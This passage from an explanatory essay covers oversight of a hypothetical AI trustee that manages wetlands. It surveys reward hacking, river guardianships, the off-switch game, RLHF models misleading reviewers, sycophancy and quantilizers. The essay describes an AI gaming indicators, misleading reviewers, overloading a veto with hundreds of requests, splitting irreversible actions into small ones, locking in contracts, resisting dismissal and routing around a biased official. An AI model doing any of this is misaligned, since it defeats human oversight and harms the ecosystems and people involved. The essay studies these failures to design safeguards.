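AI developers have built similar baskets by combining several reward models, which score a language model's answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They scored each answer by its lowest rating, or by its average rating minus a penalty for variation among the ratings. Both methods greatly reduced gaming compared with a single reward model.

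In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such groups of reward models reduced gaming but did not end it, because the language model could still exploit mistakes that every reward model made. Reward models that differed from the earliest stage of training worked better together than those that differed only in the last stage, but they still shared some errors.

Ecological baskets can have the same weakness. Plan Vivo calculates three of its five measures from the same species records and, on land, the other two from satellite images. If software assigns a bird call to the wrong species, that error could raise all three species measures at once. If a sham plan had a 5% chance of looking successful in each of five independent sources of data, it would look successful in all five once in 3.2 million attempts. With only two sources, it would do so once in 400.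 Site visits every five years also check the habitat map, but a trustee's basket should draw on more kinds of evidence, even if that means fewer measures.

### Language models with two targets

In many parts of an ecosystem, too much is as bad as too little. A wood needs some deer, but too many eat every sapling. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add and saw its reward, which fell if a quantity moved too far above or below its target.

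The two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mostly managed to keep one quantity near its target. With two, they often started well and then kept adding to one of them. In one run, GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts until the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target, even though the random changes were only a few units at a time and overshooting lowered its reward.

In another task, the models divided ten units between two goals at each step, and each goal had diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the same goal for the last 90 steps. An explicit reminder to balance the goals helped considerably, but some runs still failed.

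Both models were small and are now old. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also ran each task only ten times per model and published examples of failures instead of overall scores. The results therefore don't show how often a current model would fail. But they suggest that a trustee's good performance in its first season is weak evidence of how it will perform in its tenth, so developers should test it over long periods with several goals at once.

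### Target ranges instead of maxima

A designer could give a trustee a range for each indicator, such as four to eight deer per square kilometer, and deduct points only when the indicator is outside it. Once the deer were within the range, the trustee would gain nothing by spending more on them. This would remove much of the pressure to take resources from whatever the objective omits, although it would give the trustee no reason to spend the savings there either.

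Plan Vivo does something similar when it pays projects to conserve habitats that are already valuable. A project earns 20 certificates per hectare each year if its combined measure stays at or above the baseline, with nothing extra for exceeding it. The payment declines to 18 certificates as the measure falls to 90% of the baseline, and below that the project gets nothing. The allowance for natural fluctuations is sensible, but the sudden drop means a tiny measurement error can change the payment by 18 certificates per hectare. Below 90%, the project also has no payment left to lose if the habitat deteriorates further that year. A payment that continued to decline gradually below 90% would avoid both problems.

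A trustee could still pursue a range too hard. If it maximized the chance of keeping deer between four and eight, it might fence the whole wood to raise that chance slightly, which would also keep out other animals. People also have to set the ranges and revise them as the climate changes. Ranges suit indicators with a known healthy level better than those people simply want to increase, such as the population of a rare orchid.

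### Indicators that the trustee cannot predict

A trustee that knows its five indicators can neglect everything else. Funders could instead publish a list of 20 and draw five at random after each season's work. A trustee that sacrificed two of the 20 would have a 45% chance of having at least one of them drawn in a given survey, and an 83% chance over three surveys. But taking the median of the five would mask one or even two collapses, so a random draw works much better with a floor that every drawn indicator must meet.

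Plan Vivo already draws new sampling locations for each survey, whereas the Wallacea method returns to the same ones. But Plan Vivo discusses the sampling plan with the project and encourages it to collect the data, so a trustee running the project would know the locations in advance.

Changing indicators makes it harder to follow trends, and measuring all 20 every year would be expensive. Funders could keep a few indicators fixed and store sound recordings, soil samples and trapped insects from every season. If they first drew butterflies or soil fungi as an indicator in year six, they could analyze the stored samples from year one for comparison.

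Training could undo much of the benefit. Over thousands of attempts with random draws, a trustee would learn which indicators come up and how to raise them with little effort. It would also learn that anything outside the list of 20 never affects its score. Funders should therefore keep some indicators out of training and use them only to decide whether the trustee should continue.

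## A human veto: river guardians and the machine that can be switched off

Indicators kept out of a trustee's training are useful only if somebody has the power to act on them and stop the trustee. That person has to judge what is good for a river or a forest, and in a few places the law already gives people this job. The Whanganui River in New Zealand and the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in southeastern Spain, are legal persons with human guardians, who can speak and object but can block very little.

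### Two guardians for the Whanganui River

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with Māori tribes, or iwi. Two people act in the river's name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the environment minister nominates the other for the government. The two sides jointly appoint both for three years.

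Nobody needs the guardians' consent to dam the river, divert it, take water from it or discharge into it. The authority that issues permits may treat the guardians as an affected party, and permits that existed in 2017 remain valid. Officials whose decisions affect the river have to take its legal status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but they still make the final decision.

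The guardians have more power over the riverbed because the government transferred the parts it owned to the river itself. Outside conservation land, the guardians act as the landowner of those parts, so people may need their consent to use them. The guardians cannot sell or mortgage this riverbed.

Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017) reported that the first guardians were Tariana Turia, a former member of parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. They took charge of a $30 million fund for projects that help the river. Keria Ponga replaced Turia in 2021, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021). There is no widely reported case of the guardians stopping a project by refusing consent to use the riverbed. SOAS concluded in 2024 that guardianships of this kind were too new to judge how well they work.

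Some Māori critics think the arrangement gives away too little power. In *The limits of legal personhood*, Simon (2026) argues that the arrangement will remain "a bicultural compromise" unless Māori can use it to exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters.

### Thirteen representatives for the Mar Menor

Fertilizer and waste from intensive farming have badly damaged the Mar Menor lagoon. In September 2022, after 639,826 people signed a petition, Spain made it the first ecosystem in Europe with legal rights. A decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (2025), divides its guardianship among three bodies, whose members are unpaid. A Committee of Representatives proposes measures and watches whether others respect the lagoon's rights. A commission of 19 guardians from local councils and interest groups monitors the law, and a scientific committee chooses indicators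 and assesses the lagoon every year.

The Committee has three members from the national government, three from the regional government of Murcia and seven citizens. A proposal needs a majority that includes at least four citizens and every representative of one of the two governments. If one official from each government withholds a vote, the proposal fails even if the other 11 members support it. The authorities can still decline a proposal that the Committee passes.

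Teresa Vicente, the law professor who led the campaign for the lagoon's rights, resigned as the Committee's president in 2025, along with its secretary. They complained that the two governments had repeatedly delayed or blocked proposals. According to Murcia Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*, both governments denied this and pointed out that the Committee had approved everything on its latest agenda. Murcia Today also reported that both governments must support each decision, but the decree requires the support of only one.

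By October 2026 the Committee was mostly asking questions and raising objections. According to its own account of that month's meeting, reproduced in El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026), the Committee requested information on groundwater and on limits to farming, and objected in the lagoon's name to a planned change in the regional law protecting the lagoon. When the citizen members proposed asking the authorities to ban jet skis, the Committee decided after a heated debate to gather data for the scientists first.

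Ramón Pagán, one of the lagoon's legal representatives, told Grodira and Siyez (*El Mar Menor y sus derechos*, 2026) that the regional government had never contacted the representatives. The national government did consult them and is spending more than €670 million on restoration. Pagán still considers the lagoon's condition critical, although Vicente reports that some lost species have begun to return.

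### Who checks the guardians

The legal change the Committee opposed shows how a guardian's interests can conflict. *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (Calvo and Almagro, 2026) reports that the party governing Murcia supports the change, which would reduce penalties for polluting the lagoon. A party spokesman insists that everything now prohibited would stay prohibited. Murcia's government also appoints three of the lagoon's 13 representatives. The voting rule limited the effect of this conflict, because the Committee could object with the votes of the national government and four citizens.

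Farming organizations also have seats among the 19 guardians, who will choose the Committee's citizen members. The decree requires these guardians to have a record of defending the lagoon. This requirement excludes open opponents, but somebody still has to decide what counts as defending the lagoon.

Genesis Energy diverts water from the headwaters of the Whanganui River to generate electricity, and it appoints one of up to 17 members of the group that writes the river's strategy. That seems acceptable, since the company knows the river well and can't control the vote. The group tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs a 75% majority, so blocking a decision would take five of 17 members.

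The Whanganui's two guardians publish an annual report, which goes to New Zealand's Parliament, and the Auditor-General audits their office. But by law the guardians themselves appoint the auditor of the river's own accounts, including the fund they administer. Industrial plants in Gujarat chose their auditors in the same way, although there is no sign of a problem on the Whanganui.

As a further check, Spain lets people outside the guardianship go to court for the lagoon. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) explains that they act in the name of the ecosystem, which is the real party to the case. A biased or inactive committee therefore can't block a lawsuit on the lagoon's behalf. A wetland with an AI trustee would benefit from the same right, whether the problem was the trustee or the people supervising it.

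### The off-switch game

An AI trustee would be easier to supervise if it had its own reasons to accept a veto. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an agent would have such reasons. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide whether it acts or is switched off.

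A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, waiting therefore gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It is above zero if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because the person stops the action only if it is bad.

Suppose a trustee wants to flood a meadow. People would value the result at either +10 or −10, and the trustee thinks +10 is more likely. The table shows the average value of acting immediately and of waiting for a person to decide.

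| Trustee's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

At 60% confidence, the trustee gains 4 points by waiting for a person who never errs and 3 by waiting for one who errs a tenth of the time. At 95% confidence, it gains half a point by waiting for the first person and loses half a point by waiting for the second. With these payoffs, waiting helps only if the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the trustee's own estimated chance of being wrong.

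Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building agents that are uncertain about what people want. A trustee, for example, should treat its canopy score as evidence of what people hoped to achieve, not as the definition of a healthy forest. The drawback is that an agent unsure about everything has to consult people on every decision.

The trustee's stated confidence also has to be justified. If training has made it 99% sure of plans that are good only 60% of the time, it will see no benefit in waiting, even though people would gain a lot if it did. A trustee that has learned to game its indicators is likely to be overconfident in this way, because high scores will have convinced it that its plans are good.

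*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. The agent's best strategy is then sometimes to avoid being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. A trustee with hundreds of water sensors would often know things its reviewer did not. Garber and colleagues also found that adding limited communication can make the agent defer less often, even though telling the reviewer more should improve decisions.

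### When the person at the switch wants something else

In the original game, the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. A trustee for a lagoon is supposed to serve the lagoon's interests instead, and the person with the veto may be an official whose party depends on farmers' votes.

Suppose this official blocks 70% of the plans that would help the lagoon and approves 70% of those that would harm it. The trustee is 60% confident that its plan would help, and the plan is worth +10 to the lagoon if it helps and −10 if it harms. Acting at once is then worth 2 points on average, while waiting for the official is worth −1, so uncertainty no longer gives the trustee a reason to wait. If it reasoned only from the lagoon's interests, it would look for a way around the official.

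Letting the trustee do so when the official is clearly biased would be risky, because a trustee with a faulty objective would also conclude that its critics were biased. If it classified a eucalyptus plantation as a healthy forest, it would treat an ecologist who kept rejecting eucalyptus as a threat to the forest. Outside observers couldn't use the trustee's confidence to determine which side was right.

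A developer can instead train a model to accept oversight without first judging whether the overseer is right. Anthropic (2026) takes roughly this approach with its Claude models in *Claude's new constitution*. When aims conflict, the model should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other ethical aims and of being helpful. Anthropic reasons that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This applies just as much to an AI trustee that is sure it knows what a lagoon needs.

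A trustee that accepts every veto will also accept bad ones, and the lagoon may suffer in the meantime. Other people have to provide the protection against a biased official. The trustee could publish each plan, the refusal and the reasons given, so that a citizen could challenge the refusal in court. A veto could also require a majority of a mixed panel instead of one official's decision, although the Mar Menor's voting rules show how easily a panel can stall.

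### Getting approval for a bad plan

A trustee can obey every veto and still get its way by influencing what the reviewer sees. Suppose it wants to build a permanent dam that would raise its bird count but stop fish from reaching their spawning grounds. It has several ways to make approval more likely:

- Its report compares the dam with the complete loss of the marsh and leaves out a cheaper, removable barrier.
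- The dam is number 212 in a batch of 400 requests, most of them about mowing and fence repairs.
- The request arrives a day before the contractor's offer expires, when the access road is already finished.
- The trustee divides the dam into twelve requests, each for a small earthwork that looks easy to undo.

If approval counts as success in training, the trustee will learn to write whatever reviewers tend to approve, even without a plan to deceive anyone. Reviewers can approve only what looks good to them, a weakness MONA shares.

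Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote computer programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the right answers.

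After this training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the tests people were likely to try.

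Those models were small and are now old, and more time would have helped the reviewers. But the problem also appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. It had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update combined several changes, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

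A trained model can also learn which people are easiest to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real people may be harder to tell apart in this way than simulated ones. But if five ecologists take turns reviewing a trustee's plans, the trustee shouldn't know whose turn it is.

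Developers should keep the people who hold the veto out of the trustee's training, as they would keep out some of the indicators. People share many weaknesses, so tricks that worked on the trainers may still work on the veto holders. The veto holders therefore need their own source of information. An ecologist who has visited the river and asks about the fish can expose a problem that even a careful reader of the trustee's report would miss.

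### One reviewer and 400 decisions

Suppose a trustee makes 400 decisions a month, and a part-time reviewer has ten hours to check them. At half an hour each, the reviewer can check 20. Checking all 400 would take 200 hours, more than a full-time job. Dividing the ten hours equally among them would allow 90 seconds each, half the shortest time that people had in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

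If one of the 400 decisions is harmful and the reviewer picks 20 at random, the reviewer has a 5% chance of reading it. If ten are harmful, the chance of reading at least one is about 40%, but on average nine and a half go unread. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the harmful decisions they read, the chance of stopping at least one of the ten falls to about 22%.

These figures also assume that the trustee does not influence which decisions the reviewer reads. If it picks the 20 "most important" ones, it can leave out any that the reviewer might reject. An honest trustee's list would be better than a random draw, so it makes sense for the reviewer to take some decisions from the list and draw the rest at random.

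What happens to unread decisions matters more than how the reviewer chooses which ones to read. If unread decisions go ahead, the veto covers 5% of what the trustee does. If they have to wait, the trustee can carry out only 20 decisions a month, which gives it a strong reason to put 20 actions into each request. The reviewer would then be approving 400 actions again, with less detail about each.

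### What a veto should cover

Most of a trustee's decisions, such as how to mow a path, are easy to correct, but some, such as draining a peat bog, are not. If 16 of the 400 decisions are hard to reverse, the reviewer can read all 16 in eight hours and spend the other two hours on four ordinary decisions drawn at random.

| Power | Reading each month | What it can prevent | How a trustee could get around it |
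|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over every action | 400 decisions | Any harmful action that the reviewer recognizes | Send more requests than anyone can read, or combine many actions in one |
| Veto over irreversible actions | 16 decisions | Lasting damage from a single action | Describe a lasting change as temporary, or divide it into small steps |
| Power to dismiss the trustee | A random sample of 20 | Continued harm, once somebody notices a pattern | Behave well until one very harmful action becomes possible |

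The second option gives by far the most protection per hour, as long as the trustee doesn't decide what counts as irreversible. People could list actions that always need approval, such as digging, draining, using poison, introducing a species or signing a contract longer than a year. The list should also cover cumulative totals, because a trustee that may remove ten trees without asking could otherwise remove ten every day.

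Dismissal works well against repeated harm. If a trustee makes ten harmful decisions every month and the reviewer reads 20 decisions at random, the chance that the reviewer has read at least one harmful decision rises from 40% after one month to about 96% after six. Dismissal comes too late to prevent a single disastrous decision. It may also change little if the replacement is a copy of the same model with the same objective, so the people who can dismiss a trustee also need the power to change what the model is trained to do.

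Nobody approves Dryad's jobs in advance, so its steward and the neighbors who may later vote on its plans would mostly have to rely on this kind of correction after the fact. The steward should hold the passwords, the bank account and an up-to-date copy of the records from the start, because a trustee whose goal is to keep a habitat in place would have a reason to resist dismissal.

On the Whanganui River, the iwi and the government must agree before they can remove a guardian. This protects an outspoken guardian from a government that wants a quieter one. For an AI trustee, it would be safer to let either side suspend it and require both to agree before it restarts. A hostile government could then suspend a good trustee at any time, so the suspension should pass control to a named human manager and expire after perhaps 60 days unless a court extends it.

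The manager also has to be able to do the trustee's job. The off-switch game gives a switched-off robot a value of 0, as if nothing happens once it stops. But if a trustee controls the sluice gates of a marsh, switching it off during a drought could kill the fish within days. If nobody else knows how to work the gates, people will hesitate to switch it off even when they have good reason to. Someone should therefore run the marsh without the trustee for a week every year, and at least one of those weeks should fall in a dry summer.

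## All six safeguards in one design: a wetland trustee worked through

A trustee for a marsh would work under all six safeguards at once, and a rule that closes one loophole can open another. The example below and its numbers are fictional.

A county owns a 100-hectare wetland that old ditches have partly drained. Two hectares are fen, a peaty wetland fed by groundwater, which took thousands of years to form. The county gives an AI trustee $200,000 a year and this objective:

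> Make the wetland as green as possible in the August satellite image. Spend no more than $200,000 a year.

The trustee considers six plans:

- Block the ditches to restore the water level, as an ecologist would.
- Plant fast-growing reeds that look green from space.
- Send surveyors to the richest corner of the site.
- Let a road builder destroy the fen in exchange for a new 10-hectare pond.
- Sign contracts that no later government could afford to cancel.
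- Send the county's reviewers more proposals than they can read.

The contracts and the mass proposals cost little, so the trustee can add them to any other plan. The table shows the percentage changes that surveys would record after five years under the other four plans. Wet weather alone would have raised every indicator by 4%.

| Plan | Greenness | Wet area in July | Plants | Birds | Water beetles | Median |
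|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the water level | −25 | +40 | +15 | +20 | +25 | +20 |
| Plant reeds | +45 | +4 | −40 | −15 | −30 | −15 |
| Survey the richest corner | +4 | +4 | +35 | +30 | +25 | +25 |
| Trade the fen for a pond | −3 | +25 | +10 | +30 | +22 | +22 |
| Do nothing | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Restoring the water lowers the site's measured greenness because open water reflects little near-infrared light. If greenness is the only indicator, the trustee plants reeds instead.

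### Adding the safeguards one at a time

The county now adds one line at a time to the objective, and the trustee looks for the best-scoring plan again.

| Safeguard | Line added to the objective | Best-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| Many indicators | Raise the median of the five indicators instead of greenness. Earn nothing if any of them falls by 20% or more. | Survey the richest corner |
| Independent monitoring | A team that you neither choose nor pay will survey random points after each season's work. | Trade the fen |
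| Payment for results | Only the change beyond that in similar wetlands counts. | Trade the fen |
| Permanence | A gain counts only if it is still there after ten years. | Trade the fen and sign the contracts |
| Irreplaceability rule | Do not dig, drain, plant or build on the fen. | Do nothing |
| Human veto | Ask a reviewer before digging, or before signing any contract longer than a year. | Do nothing |

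Three of these lines give the trustee a reason to adopt a plan that was previously useless. Steering surveyors was pointless while a satellite did all the measuring, but it becomes useful once the measurements include plants and birds. The ten-year rule makes the contracts attractive. If a later government has a 30% chance of undoing the work and the contracts reduce this to 5%, the expected credit for the fen trade rises from 12.6 to 17.1 points. The veto gives the trustee a reason to overload the reviewers.

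Several safeguards fail to catch the fen trade because the fen is only 2% of the site. If the monitors survey 50 random points, there is a 36% chance that none falls on the fen. Even if one does, the common species in the new pond add more to the totals than the loss of the fen takes away.

With all six lines in place, the trustee does nothing, because the 20% floor also blocks the good plan, which is to restore the water. The county can fix this by exempting greenness from the floor, since an ecologist would expect it to fall. But the trustee shouldn't decide which indicators to exempt, because it could then exempt every indicator its plan would harm. Restoring the water then scores best, but the trustee would still gain by hiding the contracts among hundreds of routine requests.

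| Plan | Many indicators | Independent monitoring | Payment for results | Permanence | Irreplaceability rule | Human veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the water level | Stops it by mistake | Allows | Allows | Delays the reward | Allows | May delay the work |
| Plant reeds | Stops | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows outside the fen | Allows |
| Survey the richest corner | Allows | Stops | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
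| Trade the fen | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Stops | Stops if someone reads it |
| Sign the contracts | Allows | Allows | Allows | Encourages | Allows | Stops if someone reads it |
| Send mass proposals | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Encourages |

Payment for results stops none of the bad plans. Comparing the site with similar wetlands removes credit for good weather, but the fen trade still produces a real rise in the indicators. None of the six safeguards stops the mass proposals. That requires a seventh, such as a limit of 20 single-action requests a month and a rule that no request goes ahead unread.

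If the safeguards block the good plan, the county loses a 16% improvement across 100 hectares. Slow review can also do harm. If contractors can work on the ditches only in September, a five-week wait for a reviewer may delay the work by a year. But because the county can try again the next September and cannot bring back a lost fen, it makes sense to accept some wrongly blocked plans to protect the fen, and to be more lenient with work that people can undo.

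### Where the safeguards conflict

Permanence conflicts with the veto because a trustee that earns credit only for lasting gains loses credit when people reverse its work, which gives it a reason to prevent reversals. The county could give it credit for reversed gains, but full credit would give it a reason to provoke reversals. Suppose a gain has a 70% chance of lasting ten years if people leave it alone. The trustee would do better with full credit after a reversal than with a 70% chance of full credit. If it gets 70% of the credit after a reversal, its expected credit is the same whether or not people reverse the gain. Somebody else has to estimate the 70%, since the trustee would benefit from a high figure.

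A reward for results after ten years also conflicts with short planning horizons, which keep a trustee from learning multi-step ways to game its score. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that training agents to be short-sighted reduced the harm from optimizing a flawed score. But a trustee that cared only about this year's indicators might never block the ditches, because the site turns less green before the birds and beetles return. If an ecologist's approval replaces the later rewards, as in MONA, the trustee can still choose to block them, but it will be only as far-sighted as the ecologist.

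More indicators leave less money to check each one. Suppose the county can pay for 200 survey points. With five indicators, each gets 40 points, and suppose the error in a measured change then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 20 indicators, each gets 10 points and the standard deviation doubles to 10. If nothing has changed at the site, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 indicators will seem to fall by 20% or more, compared with about 0.02% for five indicators. A second survey would catch most of these false alarms, but it costs as much as the first. Measuring five indicators well, with an occasional broader survey, would probably be better for the wetland than measuring 20 poorly every year.

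The absolute rule protecting the fen could eventually lead to its loss. If a warmer climate dries up the spring that feeds the fen, the only remedy might be a new channel, which the rule forbids. People therefore need a way to change the rule. But the possibility of a change gives the trustee a reason to exaggerate the fen's decline, or to neglect the fen until it really is beyond saving, because the land would then be available for a pond. To remove this incentive, the county could refuse credit for anything that replaces the fen, even after taking the fen off the protected list.

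### Limiting the search itself

Each new line dealt with a plan somebody had already thought of. A capable optimizer would look for others, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that there are too many possible failures to rule out one by one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Random behavior is safe in the paper's model because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

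Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. This is pessimistic for wetlands, where someone who knows that losing one rare orchid is bad can guess that losing another is bad too. Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting optimization by the right amount can produce better results than the agent's uninformed starting point, but their proof doesn't show how to find that amount.

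Conservation finance has little experience with limits of this kind. The closest is probably the newer forest-credit rule that gives projects a baseline calculated for the whole region, which leaves developers no reference areas to search through. For AI agents, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed a more general limit called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which Taylor presented at a 2016 workshop. The procedure has three steps:

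1. Collect the plans that people would ordinarily make, and estimate how likely people are to choose each one.
2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Draw one at random from the top fraction q, giving plans that people choose more often a proportionally higher chance.

With 1,000 equally likely plans from wetland managers and q = 10%, the trustee would draw one of the top 100.

### Why harm can rise by at most 1/q

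Let p(a) be the chance that an ordinary planner would choose plan a, and let c(a) be the harm it would do, which is zero or more. Drawing only from the top fraction q multiplies the chance of each plan within that fraction by 1/q and reduces the chance of every other plan to zero. No plan can therefore have a chance greater than p(a)/q. Adding up over all plans gives

expected harm ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

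The last sum is the expected harm from an ordinary plan. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times the ordinary harm on average, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

Suppose that one ordinary plan in 10,000 would destroy the fen, a loss of 1,000 points, and that all such plans have very high scores. An ordinary plan then does 0.1 points of harm on average. The benefits in the table come from the earlier bell-curve model, in which true value and error contribute equally to a high score.

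| Fraction q | Average benefit | Chance of losing the fen, at most | Average harm, at most | Benefit minus greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.04% | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.1% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1% | 10 | −8.1 |

The best choice here is to draw from about the top quarter. If only one ordinary plan in a million destroyed the fen, drawing from the top 1% would be worth at least 1.8 points. A trustee that instead compared 100,000 plans from the original list and took the best would almost certainly find one that destroys the fen and carry it out.

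No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. If a method chose any plan with probability above p(a)/q, the guarantee would fail when all the harm came from that plan. Within that limit, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring plans each get exactly p(a)/q, as they do in a quantilizer.

### Costs and objections

A quantilizer gives up the exceptional plans along with the dangerous ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that such limits will reduce performance too much, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not just the harmful part. For the wetland, the loss depends on how good ordinary plans are. Choosing randomly among the managers' better plans loses little if they already know that the ditches need blocking, but a quantilizer won't find a new idea if restoration needs one.

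The guarantee also does not protect against harm that is already common. If one manager in five would plant reeds, a trustee that draws from the top 10% might plant reeds every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example of this problem for limited optimization generally. A limited method raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60 when the score overrated rare, poor answers, but a limited method reduced it to 0.04 when the score overrated an answer that was already common.

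Repeated decisions can weaken the tenfold limit. Suppose three small earthworks together would drain the fen, and an ordinary manager has a 1% chance of choosing each one independently, so the chance of all three is one in a million. A trustee that draws each decision separately from the top 10% could raise each chance to 10%. The chance of all three would then be one in 1,000, a thousandfold increase. Drawing a plan for the whole year at once restores the tenfold limit, but the county then needs a collection of ordinary yearly plans to draw from. The limit also holds for separate decisions if their harms simply add up.

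MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects. Suppose managers' plans do an average of 5 points of unmeasured harm and 6 points of unmeasured good. A quantilizer at 10% could raise the harm to 50 points without preserving the good. The forum post *when to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing suits cases where the unmeasured effects can only be bad. If they can be good or bad without limit, only imitating people exactly gives a guarantee.

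A trustworthy collection of ordinary plans is also hard to obtain. A few hundred real management plans may not include any for an unusual drought, so a developer might train a model to imitate managers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed why this is risky for a related method, which penalizes an agent for departing from such a model. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take, and an optimizer can exploit that uncertainty. If real managers would trade away the fen once in 10,000 times but the model puts the chance at 1%, a quantilizer at 10% could do it up to a tenth of the time. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can run their version yet.

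### Stopping the search early

Another approach is to let the agent optimize normally and stop it before the true result starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. Without a stopping rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their rule stops training when

(gain in score) / (change in behavior) < sin(θ) × (size of the reward)

Here θ is the largest angle that the designers think could separate the measured goal from the true one. At 0° the two goals rank all behavior identically. Once the score rises too slowly for each unit of change in behavior, continuing would worsen results on at least one possible true goal within that angle. The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers underestimate θ,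 and nobody knows the angle between five wetland indicators and the goal of a healthy wetland.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method for calculating how many candidates to compare, using a sample whose true quality is known. The county could pay ecologists to assess a few hundred past plans in detail and use the results to set the limit. This would work only while new plans resembled the old ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that this is a reason to impose a limit. That is a fair argument for caution, but designers would still have to guess where to set the limit.

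In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety filter makes it unnecessary to limit the number of options considered. Simulated robots chose among up to 75 possible movements, using a checker with errors deliberately built into its predictions. In one test, the filter removed every movement that the checker predicted to be unsafe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe movements the robots chose still rose from 95 to 161, because a larger search found more movements whose danger the checker had missed. A rule against plans that would harm the fen has the same weakness if it relies on the trustee's own forecasts.

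More search still helped slightly overall. Across all 60 tasks, choosing among 75 movements instead of taking the first one raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut the share of attempts with safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect checker, violations fell to 4.5%. Choosing randomly with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring movement, helped modestly in some cases. For example, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the checker underestimated how strongly the robot's arm would respond.

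Designers can also lower the scores of unfamiliar candidates instead of comparing fewer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, accuracy kept improving with this method as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell. A wetland trustee could similarly lower the scores of plans unlike any whose results people have seen, though this would also penalize good new ideas.

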